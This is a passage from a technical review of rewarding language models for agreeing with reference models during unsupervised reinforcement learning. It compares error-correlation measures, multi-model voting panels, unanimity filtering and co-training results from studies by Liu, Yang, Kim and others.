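where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose that two models are right on 60% of ten-option questions and agree on 50% of them. Their chance agreement is 0.378 and their CAPA is 0.20. Two models that are right on 90% and agree on 85% have a chance agreement of 0.811 and a CAPA of 0.21. Their raw agreement rates look very different, but relative to chance the two pairs are about equally similar.

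An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Two models that were always wrong would get the maximum score even if they never gave the same answer. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which suits an agreement reward better because a wrong answer earns the reward only if it matches the reference model's.

Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular frontier models become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy with CAPA. This adjustment is incomplete because its chance term assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, so tempting wrong options still raise the score.

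Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a reference and graded the other models against its answers. In effect, each model's score was its average agreement reward with that reference. Models less accurate than the reference scored above their true accuracy, especially if they came from the same developer, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Models more accurate than the reference scored too low.

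Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when the judge decided on its own whether written answers were right. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the more similar a model was to the judge, the higher it scored, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

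Accuracy can outweigh diversity in the choice of models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. The firms hired the best applicants, as judged by human ratings, when they used the latest models from several companies, which were individually the most accurate but more correlated than randomly chosen models. This was one test with 30 applicants and 15 firms, and hiring is far from mathematics.

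### One model resampled, a size ladder and a mixed panel

Unlike these match rates, Liu's ρ doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models give. Liu measured it for three kinds of panel: one model sampled several times, a "ladder" of three Qwen3 models with 32, 80 and 235 billion parameters, and a mix of four families. The mixed panel contains the largest of those Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. GSM8K in the table is a set of grade-school word problems.

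| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model resampled | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen size ladder | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Four families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The resampled model's correlation stays below 1 because random sampling sometimes gives a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. On every benchmark, both panels of distinct models have correlations at least 0.10 lower than the resampled model's.

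The gap between the ladder and the mixed panel is much less certain. The mixed panel's average correlation is lower because of two benchmarks, MATH-500, where its correlation is lower by 0.10, and AIME 2024, where it is lower by 0.25. On GSM8K, GPQA and AIME 2025, its correlation is higher by 0.03 to 0.05. Without AIME 2024, both panels average 0.49. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the correlation for a single pair of models has a standard error of roughly 0.15. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, but these models miss so few of them that the estimate depends on a small number of errors.

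A correlation can also be low just because one model is weaker. Suppose a large model is right on 80% of questions, and a small one is right on 60%, all of which the large model also gets right. Their error correlation is only 0.61, below that of the resampled model, although the small model is never right where the large one is wrong. Differences in strength like this may explain part of the ladder's apparent independence. The comparison therefore supports using a different model rather than resampling the same one, but gives little reason to prefer another family to another size.

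### Overlap between small models before training

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for another family, at least for small models. Before any reinforcement learning, they sampled one answer from each of several base models to 500 competition problems from MATH. They then compared 12 pairs, which included the same model run with different random seeds, models from the same family, and models from different families. The table shows the pairs that include Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B.

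κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often than chance two models are both right or both wrong. It is 0 at chance level and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. The other columns are shares of all 500 questions.

| Pair | κ | Exactly one correct | Both give the same wrong answer | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B with itself | 0.56 | 22.0% | 4.4% | 62.6% |
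| … with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 24.2% | 4.2% | 63.2% |
| … with MiniCPM3-4B | 0.41 | 29.4% | 4.4% | 60.4% |
| … with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.38 | 31.2% | 4.0% | 55.4% |
| … with Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 31.2% | 2.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with itself | 0.58 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 74.6% |
| … with Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 24.2% | 3.8% | 69.8% |
| … with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 24.4% | 4.0% | 70.4% |
| … with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 29.4% | 1.8% | 71.4% |

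Exactly one model was correct on 29–33% of the questions in the five cross-family pairs, compared with 19–25% when a model was paired with itself. The figure was about 24% for all three same-family pairs, so another size or generation of Qwen was hardly more independent than a second sample from the same model. κ was at least 0.51 for every same-family pair and at most 0.42 for every cross-family pair.

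The share of questions with exactly one correct model depends on accuracy as well as on overlap. If both models have accuracy a and error correlation ρ, the share is

2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.4, two models with 50% accuracy would disagree 30% of the time, but two with 90% accuracy would disagree only 11% of the time because they make fewer mistakes. The disagreement rate is always at least the difference between the two models' accuracies.

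κ adjusts for accuracy, so it can show how much of a difference is real. Qwen2.5-7B was right about 65% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 48%. Pairing Qwen with Llama instead of with itself raises the share of questions with exactly one correct answer by 10.4 points. If κ had stayed at 0.58, Llama's lower accuracy would still have added about 2 of those points. The other 8 reflect errors that overlap less.

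An agreement reward needs questions on which the reference is right and the policy is wrong, but the "exactly one correct" column also includes questions on which only the policy is right. Qwen2.5-3B was right on about 52% of the questions and Llama-3.2-3B on about 43%, so the 31.2% on which exactly one was right splits into roughly 20% for Qwen alone and 11% for Llama alone. When Qwen2.5-3B was paired with itself, the second sample was also the only correct one on 11%. Judged on single answers, then, Llama could correct Qwen no more often than a second Qwen sample could. The extra questions on which exactly one answer was right in the Llama pairing were mostly ones that Qwen already got right.

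That comparison is a bit unfair to Llama. A second attempt often succeeds by luck, and a pseudo-label from 12 samples removes most of that luck, whereas some of Llama's corrections may come from problems it reliably solves. With only one answer per question, we can't tell lucky corrections from reliable ones. The case for a Qwen reference is clearer when Llama is the policy, since Qwen could correct it on roughly 20% of the questions.

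As the last column shows, at least one of two samples from Qwen2.5-7B was right on 74.6% of the questions. Replacing one of those samples with one from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B lowered this to 71.4%.

Shared wrong answers were rare on these questions, and rarest with Llama. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer on 1.8% of the questions, or about 6% of those they both missed. That second share was about 20% when Qwen2.5-7B was compared with itself. Both shares are far below the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests, where a wrong model has only a few options to choose from. A policy is therefore less likely to earn a reward for a shared mistake on open-ended mathematics than on multiple-choice tests. The counts are small, though, since 1.8% of 500 questions is nine.

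### Predicting shared errors without an answer key

All the measures so far except raw agreement need an answer key, at least on a sample of questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, test whether ordinary text from two models can predict how often they will fail together. Their method uses file compression. If two texts share patterns, a compressor that has already seen the first needs little extra space for the second. With C for compressed size and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance is

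[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and calculated this distance for all 703 pairs of models. Part of the distance reflects only which characters each model uses, so they shuffled the bytes in every response, measured the distance again, and kept the part of the original distance that the shuffled version didn't predict.

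They then measured shared errors on ten benchmarks, with five answers per model to each question. They compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives 25 comparisons per question. Their measure is the number of comparisons in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. For example, if one model gives the wrong answer "B" three times and the correct answer twice, while the other gives "B" four times and the correct answer once, they share the wrong answer in 3 × 4 = 12 comparisons and are both right in 2 × 1 = 2. At least one is wrong in the remaining 23, so the rate is 12/23, or 0.52. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the rate expected by chance and rescaled the result, much as CAPA does. They estimated the chance rate from how often each of the two models is wrong and how often the other 36 models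 agree on a wrong answer to the same question.

Pairs of models with a larger compression distance shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between compression distance and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval included zero on six of them. The corrected rate of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, a drop of 48%. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing about shared errors after controlling for accuracy.

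The prediction is weak for a single pair, since a rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ranks. Without the correction, compression distance had a slight correlation in the opposite direction. The chance rate already includes wrong answers that most models choose, so the corrected score doesn't show errors that the whole population shares, even though a reference model with those errors would still reward them. Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as observational and haven't tested whether choosing distant models improves a group's answers. For a trainer without an answer key, the method might narrow a list of candidates, but it can't replace a small set of checked questions.

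### Whether the independence lasts

Every measurement above was taken at a single point, before any of the models had learned from another's labels. These measurements can identify pairs whose errors start out fairly independent, but a model's errors change with later training, so a pair may not stay independent under a shared reward.

In Bradley's data, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct shared far fewer wrong answers with the other 36 models than they shared with one another, which would make it an attractive reference by this measure. Neither the Llama 3 70B base model nor the later Llama 3.1 70B Instruct stood out in this way, so neither the base weights nor the family explains the difference. The likely cause is Meta's instruction training. If so, that training made the model less like the others, whereas an agreement reward pushes models to become more alike.

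## Tests of model panels without training

A vote between two models should be right more often when their errors overlap less. Researchers can test this without training by having several models answer questions with known answers, combining the responses, and comparing the combined accuracy with a single model's. Liu ran the most detailed of the tests that, like an agreement reward, check whether final answers match.

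### Choosing among twelve candidates

In Liu's main experiment, Qwen3-235B answers each question 12 times. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solve the question once each, without seeing Qwen's answers or one another's. Each of Qwen's 12 responses scores a point for every panel model that reaches the same final answer, and the response with the most points wins. Ties go to the answer Qwen gave more often. If Qwen were being trained, these points would be close to its agreement reward.

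Liu compares the panel with three other ways of choosing among Qwen's candidate answers. Self-consistency takes the most frequent answer, the same vote that TTRL uses for its pseudo-labels. With a self-scoring verifier, Qwen rates each of its own candidates from 0 to 10. An oracle picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, which sets the upper limit for any way of choosing among them.

On AIME 2024, the panel chose the right answer on 56.7% of questions and self-consistency on 36.7%, a difference of six questions out of 30. On MATH-500, the panel scored 96.6% and self-consistency 95.2%, a difference of seven questions out of 500. OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, is better evidence. The panel scored 72.6% there and self-consistency 65.4%, a difference of about 48 questions. The gains on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K were between 0.5 and 2.6 points. On AIME 2025, the panel scored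 40.0% in the main table and self-consistency 33.3%, but an appendix table lists the same panel at 33.3%, which would mean no gain.

The self-scoring verifier did worst on most benchmarks, scoring 30.0% on AIME 2024 and 93.2% on MATH-500. Liu also tested four trained reward models, which score each candidate's full reasoning. The best of them on mathematics, AceMath-72B, matched the panel on AIME 2024. It scored 95.6% on MATH-500, and its difference from the panel there could easily be chance. The panel therefore did about as well as a reward model that needs labelled training data.

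The oracle also scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, so the panel found every right answer among Qwen's candidates. When the panel answered directly, with Qwen as a fourth voter, it got 21 questions right (70.0%) instead of 17. On at least four questions, then, the panel had the right answer but none of Qwen's 12 responses did, so Qwen would have learned nothing from that answer as a pseudo-label. A pool's accuracy therefore overstates its usefulness for training when the policy never samples the right answer.

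### Doubts about the scores

Liu's paper is a preprint by a single author, and some of its scores look too low. The four-model panel, answering directly, got 45.8% on MMLU-Pro. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026, not the Kim of the leaderboard study above) tested 30 models on a random sample of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, and they averaged 75%. On AIME 2025, Liu's panel got 43.3%. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) reports 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, when it votes over many samples. Liu's models may have answered without the long reasoning that raises scores on such questions.

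The panel scored 36.9% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Liu writes that the grader compared option letters, but the wrong answers quoted in the appendix are free text, such as 2,500 revolutions where the key has 3,536. Probably the models never saw the options and the grader compared their wording with the key's. If so, the grader marked some right answers wrong, as Liu found in two of the six unanimous "errors". Comparisons between the selectors still have some value because they all faced the same grader, but the GPQA scores are weak evidence of how well these models would label science questions.

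### Stronger voters or more independent ones

Liu attributes the panel's advantage to independent errors. However, the main experiment compares the panel only with Qwen's own votes, and Qwen was not the strongest member. In a robustness check, Liu repeated the experiment with 12 candidates from DeepSeek-V3.2, so the panel can also be compared with another of its members. The panel columns below show results for four models answering once each.

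| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen, vote of 12 samples | DeepSeek, vote of 12 samples | Four-model panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.3 |

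Replacing Qwen with DeepSeek closes most of the gap on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. Compared with the better of the two on each benchmark, the panel scores 0.1 to 6.7 points higher on six benchmarks and 10 points (three questions) lower on AIME 2025. It uses four answers per question instead of 12. But Liu doesn't report results for repeated sampling of Claude or Kimi, so we can't tell from the table whether the panel beats its best member sampled that way.

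Liu tried to separate independence from strength with a matched comparison. In one arm, a single model casts all k votes, and Liu averages the results over the four models. In the other, k different models cast one vote each, and Liu averages the results over every choice of k models. Both arms use the same models equally often, so the average voter is equally accurate. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels were ahead by 13.3 points with two voters, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, so nearly the whole effect comes from the 30 questions in AIME 2024.

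The two-voter result is also hard to explain. A pool of two that breaks ties at random is only as accurate as its average member, as shown earlier, so independence can't produce the 13-point gain. Liu doesn't give the tie rule for this test, and a rule that happened to favour the stronger model would produce a gain. Decoding could also contribute, since Liu sampled repeated answers at random but took each model's single answers greedily, always choosing the likeliest next token. Either cause could also inflate the results for three and four voters.

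Other tests varied the members of the pool:

- Size: averaged over every panel of a given size, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 0.41 with two models to 0.73 with six. On GSM8K, where there was little left to gain, it rose from 0.96 to 0.99.
- Removing one member: on AIME 2024, the panel fell from 0.70 to 0.50 without Claude or Kimi and rose to 0.77 without Qwen or DeepSeek. That is 15 or 23 questions instead of 21.
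- Open models only: without Claude, the panel's choices among Qwen's candidates were 53.3% right on AIME 2024 instead of 56.7%, and 70.5% instead of 72.6% on OlympiadBench.
- Stronger models: a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 73.7% on OlympiadBench and 96.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as the original panel. It reached the oracle's limit on both AIME sets, so Qwen's candidates left it no room to do better there.

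Liu concludes from the removals that the signal comes from the whole panel and not from one dominant model. The removals also fit a simpler explanation, that dropping weak voters helps and dropping strong ones hurts. We can't tell the two explanations apart with only 30 questions.

Liu found that weighting each vote by the model's accuracy changed the results by at most 1.1 points, and concluded that a plain vote is enough. But a small change is largely expected with three voters. Two models that agree outvote the third unless its weight is greater than theirs combined, so the weights decide only the questions on which all three disagree. Weighting could matter much more in a larger pool, or in one that counts many samples from each model.

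### When the best model alone is better

Liu concedes that voting is limited when the models are unequal, and results on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, show this. Alone, the four models passed between 81.1% and 93.3% of the tests. Liu grouped their programs by whether they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs and chose one from the largest group. The chosen programs passed 90.9%, less than the best model alone.

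A panel beats its best member only if the others are close enough to it in accuracy. Suppose three models make independent errors and the panel is right when at least two of them are. If the best model is right 80% of the time and the others 60%, the panel is right 74.4% of the time. If the others are right 70% of the time, the panel reaches 82.6%. The panel beats the best model only if the odds of a weaker one being right exceed the square root of the best one's odds. With the best at 80%, its odds are 4 to 1, so the others need odds above 2 to 1, or about 67% accuracy. With the best at 90%, they need to be above 75%. Shared errors make the requirement stricter.

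Kim measured how often real panels meet it. Kim tested every group of three from 30 models on the 356 MMLU-Pro questions that all 30 answered in a readable form. In every group, at least one model was right on some questions that the best member missed, but the vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of groups. This test is hard on the vote because Kim picked the best member using the same questions, which favors models that got lucky on them. When Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and ran the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.71% of groups. The rate was similarly low on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

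Kim also found that some measures of diversity mostly reflect how inaccurate the models are. The share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their average error rate, so a trainer who picked references by this measure would pick the worst ones. After Kim adjusted for accuracy, panels whose members failed together less often gained more from voting. The direction of this effect was stable, but its size varied with the questions and models.

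A vote among unequal models can be much less accurate than the best of them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge candidate answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the models scored 62.72%, 46.23% and 42.38% alone, and their plain majority vote scored 50.75%, about the average of the three. Adding more model families doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another, was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes and did little or no better than its best member.

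### Repeated samples of the best model against a mixture

Research on *Mixture-of-Agents* makes the same comparison but combines answers differently. Several models, the proposers, each write a response, and another model, the aggregator, reads them all and writes a new one, with no voting. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that a larger and more diverse set of proposers gives better results.

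Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced a six-model mixture with six samples from its best proposer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a response to GPT-4's, the six samples won 65.7% of comparisons and the mixture won 59.1%. The mixture's members were very unequal, with the best, WizardLM-2-8x22B, winning 53.1% alone and the weakest 25.4%.

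Li and colleagues then combined three smaller models, each strongest on a different test. On each test, combining six samples from the strongest model beat all 13 mixtures they tried. The margin over the best mixture was 0.1 points on MMLU, 0.8 on MATH and 3.75 on CRUX, a test of reasoning about what short Python programs do. On MATH, however, the mathematics model scored 69.57% by itself and 68.42% after the aggregator, which was weaker at mathematics, combined its samples.

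In a regression across more than 70 proposer sets, the proposers' average accuracy mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as their diversity, per standard deviation of each. The diversity measure captured how different the responses were, not whether the models failed on different questions, and some of the diversity came from raising the sampling temperature. The result is therefore weaker evidence about independent errors than it might seem.

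The two lines of work are compatible. Liu shows that a panel beats repeated samples from one of its weaker members, while Li and colleagues show that repeated samples from the best member can beat a panel that includes much weaker models. Picking the best model also requires knowing which one it is, and Li and colleagues knew this from the answer keys to their tests. When they combined their three specialists' tasks, so that no model was best throughout, two mixtures of models beat six samples from the best overall model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

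Li and colleagues' results for two equally strong models are the most useful for choosing a reference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct both scored about 66% on MMLU. With Qwen as the aggregator, six Qwen responses gave 69.01%, three responses from each model gave 70.73%, and six Llama responses gave 71.27%. They count the Llama result in favor of repeated sampling from one model, but it also crosses families, since Qwen aggregated Llama's answers. In another test, they first combined 30 Qwen samples. Adding Llama then raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a DeepSeek coding model five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

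Applied to an agreement reward, Li and colleagues' method would use a single strong reference model that answers several times. This would be self-rewarding only if the policy were the best model available.

### Giving a weaker model a smaller vote

A weaker model can still help if it has less influence. Komiyama and colleagues draw many samples from each model, multiply each model's answer frequencies by a weight and choose the answer with the highest total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a strong model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40%. A weak model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong one 5%, and various other answers the rest of the time. With a weight of 0.8 on the strong model and 0.2 on the weak one, the right answer wins 38% to 37%. The weak model can change the result when the strong model's top two answers are close, but it can't overturn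 an answer that the strong model gives almost every time.

On AIME 2025, combining GPT-OSS-20B with Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 in this way raised the score from 90.0% to 93.3%, a gain of one question out of 30. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, an Nvidia model, scored 73.0% alone. The method needs an answer key because it searches for the weights that produce the most correct answers.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) reports the same pattern from a much larger set of 767,520 multiple-choice answers and a test of digital forensics. Equal weights worked for models of similar strength with complementary errors. In the forensics test, a pair with a wide accuracy gap gained only when one model had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) adds that pooling full answer distributions can recover the right answer even when no member ranks it first. For example,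 two models might rank different wrong answers first and both rank the right one second. Counting only each model's top answer loses this information, but a trainer who already draws 12 samples per reference could add up the samples instead.

### Rewarding only unanimous answers

A trainer can skip the questions on which the references disagree, rather than try to improve their labels. This works only if agreement is a good sign of correctness, which is a different property from accuracy. Liu measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels were more accurate than one model resampled, but their AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Across all the panels Liu tried, those with less correlated errors gained more over their best member, while AUROC depended mostly on the members' accuracy.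 One possible reason is that a weak member often breaks unanimity on questions that the others get right, so a split vote is weaker evidence of an error.

Independent references therefore help a trainer who wants the best label for every question, but accuracy matters more for a trainer who filters by agreement. The table shows how filtering affected Liu's four-model panel.

| Benchmark | Right, all questions | Share unanimous | Right when unanimous | Share with three or more agreeing | Right when three or more agree |
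|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 40.0% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 55.9% |

On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 425 questions and wrong on two of them. Keeping only the unanimous questions removed 20 of the 22 wrong labels, but also 55 right ones. On OlympiadBench, the same filter removed about 150 wrong labels and about 160 right ones. On the two AIME sets, three or more models agreed on only 27 of the 60 questions. They were right on all 27, but that is still compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

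The remaining questions are also easier. If the policy already answers them correctly every time, they provide no training signal. A filter is therefore most useful when the policy is much weaker than the references, so questions that are easy for the references are still hard for the policy. The looser rule of three out of four is probably better for competition mathematics. On MATH-500, it added 46 questions to the unanimous ones, about 41 of them with correct labels.

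*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that filtering also works better than voting when one model repeats a task. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most two points. For three of the four models, answering only the 54% to 62% of questions on which all three runs agreed improved accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

Liu reduced the number of answers needed for filtering by asking two models first and calling the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the full four-model panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per question on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024. The match is nearly automatic, because when the first two models agree, the other two can at most tie with them.

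Strong models from different companies can all agree and still be wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judge models. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. They found that the average isn't enough to choose a voting rule, because the best rule depends on whether mistakes are shared by most judges or only by a small group. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and the shared mistakes, and to choose the rule before applying it to new data.

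## Training with another family or a separately trained copy as reference

The panel tests kept the models fixed. In training, the policy and a co-trained reference both change with every update, so a pair that starts out well matched may not stay that way. Yang and colleagues ran the most complete test of this. They trained four language models without answers on problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Qwen2.5-3B trained alongside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama models were already instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models were base models.

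Each model was rewarded for matching the majority answer among 12 samples from its partner, and went through the problems twice. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on seven benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC (an American school contest) for mathematics, HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench for programming, and GPQA for science. Training used only mathematics, so the other four benchmarks measure whether the gains carry over to programming and science.

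### Four references at increasing distance

Yang and colleagues compared four sources for the pseudo-label, each further from the policy than the one before. The last column gives the share of questions on which the two models' majority answers still matched at the end of training, averaged over the four policies.

| Source of the pseudo-label | What differs from the policy | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
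| The policy's own samples (TTRL) | nothing | 100% |
| A separately trained copy | its own samples and updates | 79.8% |
| A model from another family | also architecture, tokenizer and pretraining | 68.4% |
| Another family, with rephrased questions | also the wording of the question | 60.4% |

For the last of these, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the training problems for one model of each pair. Most rewrites put the problem into a concrete scenario and roughly doubled its length. For example, the earlier question about vertical asymptotes became one about the temperature of a chemical reaction. Yang and colleagues checked 300 rewrites, and the answer stayed the same in all of them.

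Averaged over the four models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was 44.0% before training. Training with the policy's own votes raised it to 47.9%, and it rose with each further step, reaching 49.8% with another family and rephrased questions. Self-rewarding therefore accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.8-point gain, and changing the reference added the other 1.9.

| Model | Untrained | Own votes (TTRL) | Best self-rewarding method | Answer key | Another family, rephrased |
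|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

The third column of scores gives each model's best result from four self-rewarding methods: TTRL, RENT, Intuitor and one that uses a moving-average reference. The average lead over these results shrinks to 1.4 points.

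GPQA adds a lot of noise to these averages. Scores on it ranged from 17.7% to 31.3%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Without GPQA, the lead over the policy's own votes was 1.6 points. On MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training problems, the lead was 5.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### How much comes from family and how much from rephrasing

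The scores for Qwen2.5-7B roughly separate the effect of the partner model from the effect of rephrasing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9% with its own votes, 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B as its partner, and 58.3% when one of the two also saw rephrased questions. Rephrasing therefore added 0.1 points for this model, although it lowered agreement by an average of 8 points across the four models.

The gain from 54.9% to 58.2% reflects two changes, since the Llama partner has separate weights and also comes from another family. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when trained with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B instead, so about three-quarters of the gain came without changing family. The remaining 0.8 points would be the effect of changing family if the two partners were otherwise equally useful. They were at least similar in strength, since Qwen2.5-3B solved about 52% of the MATH problems in the overlap test before training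 and Llama-3.1-8B about 48%.

Yang and colleagues argue more generally that disagreement drives the gains. Across twelve runs, three for each of the four models, they found a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.002) between the final disagreement between partners and the improvement over TTRL. They used a repeated-measures correlation, which removes each model's average and measures only whether the two quantities move together within a model.

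The correlation is weaker evidence than its coefficient suggests. Each model contributes only three points, in the same order of steps, and both disagreement and accuracy tend to rise from one step to the next. Anything else that rises over the steps would correlate with the gains too. Two models that train together also share a single agreement rate, so the twelve points probably come from fewer than twelve independent experiments.

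Disagreement also produces wrong labels. When two models vote for different answers, at least one is wrong, so at least one policy receives a wrong label. If partners agree on 60.4% of questions, the average accuracy of the labels they exchange can't exceed 80.2%, even if every shared answer is right. At 79.8% agreement, the limit is 89.9%. The pairs that disagreed most nevertheless ended up most accurate, so a wrong label from a distant partner probably does less damage than one from a close partner. That would fit the earlier argument that a label does harm only when the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

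### Why a second copy helps at all

The improvement from a separately trained copy is more surprising than the improvement from another family. Under the equations behind Theorem 1, a copy has no advantage, because when two models start with the same probability of being right, the threshold is one half, just as it is for a self-rewarding policy. Yet Yang and colleagues found that even a copy beat the self-rewarding baselines on average.

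One likely reason is that the equations describe one question at a time, whereas the worst failures involve many questions at once. A self-rewarding policy can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to everything. With a separate copy as reference, a policy that starts doing this earns nothing until the copy settles on the same answer, so the two models could still drift to that answer, but only together.

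The two copies also diverge by chance. They draw different samples from the first step onward, receive different labels on close questions and so make different updates. By the end they disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, more than one would expect if training drove them to the same answers, though two passes may be too few for them to converge.

### Collapse over the course of training

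Some self-rewarding runs ended worse than the benchmark scores above suggest. At the end of training, the co-trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 than the same models trained on their own votes, compared with gaps of 2.0 and 4.6 points in the benchmark table. The TTRL scores in that table almost certainly come from checkpoints saved before accuracy fell, as Yang and colleagues state for one of their later runs.

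Picking a checkpoint from before a collapse requires questions with known answers. Someone who uses an agreement reward because they have no answer key may not notice the collapse in time, since the reward stays high. For them, the 22-point gap at the end of the run may matter more than the 2-point gap between the best checkpoints.

The self-rewarding methods failed in different ways:

- TTRL fell sharply late in the run on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B. On the two 3B models it stayed below the co-trained versions for most of the run.
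- RENT quickly drove the variation in its reward towards zero, and responses grew until they hit the cap of 3,072 tokens. Accuracy then collapsed.
- Intuitor also lost much of its reward variation, and on some models the response length became abnormal.

GRPO cannot learn without variation in the reward. Under TTRL, this variation shrank less than under RENT, but the pseudo-labels became less accurate as training reinforced wrong majority answers. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B generated pseudo-labels for each other, reward variation and label accuracy held up until the end of training, and response length stayed fairly stable.

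### A Llama partner against a Qwen partner

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: alone on its own votes, with a second Llama-3.1-8B, and with Qwen2.5-7B. The run on its own votes collapsed. The two Llamas came to agree much sooner than Llama and Qwen did. For most of training, Llama was more accurate with Qwen than with the second Llama.

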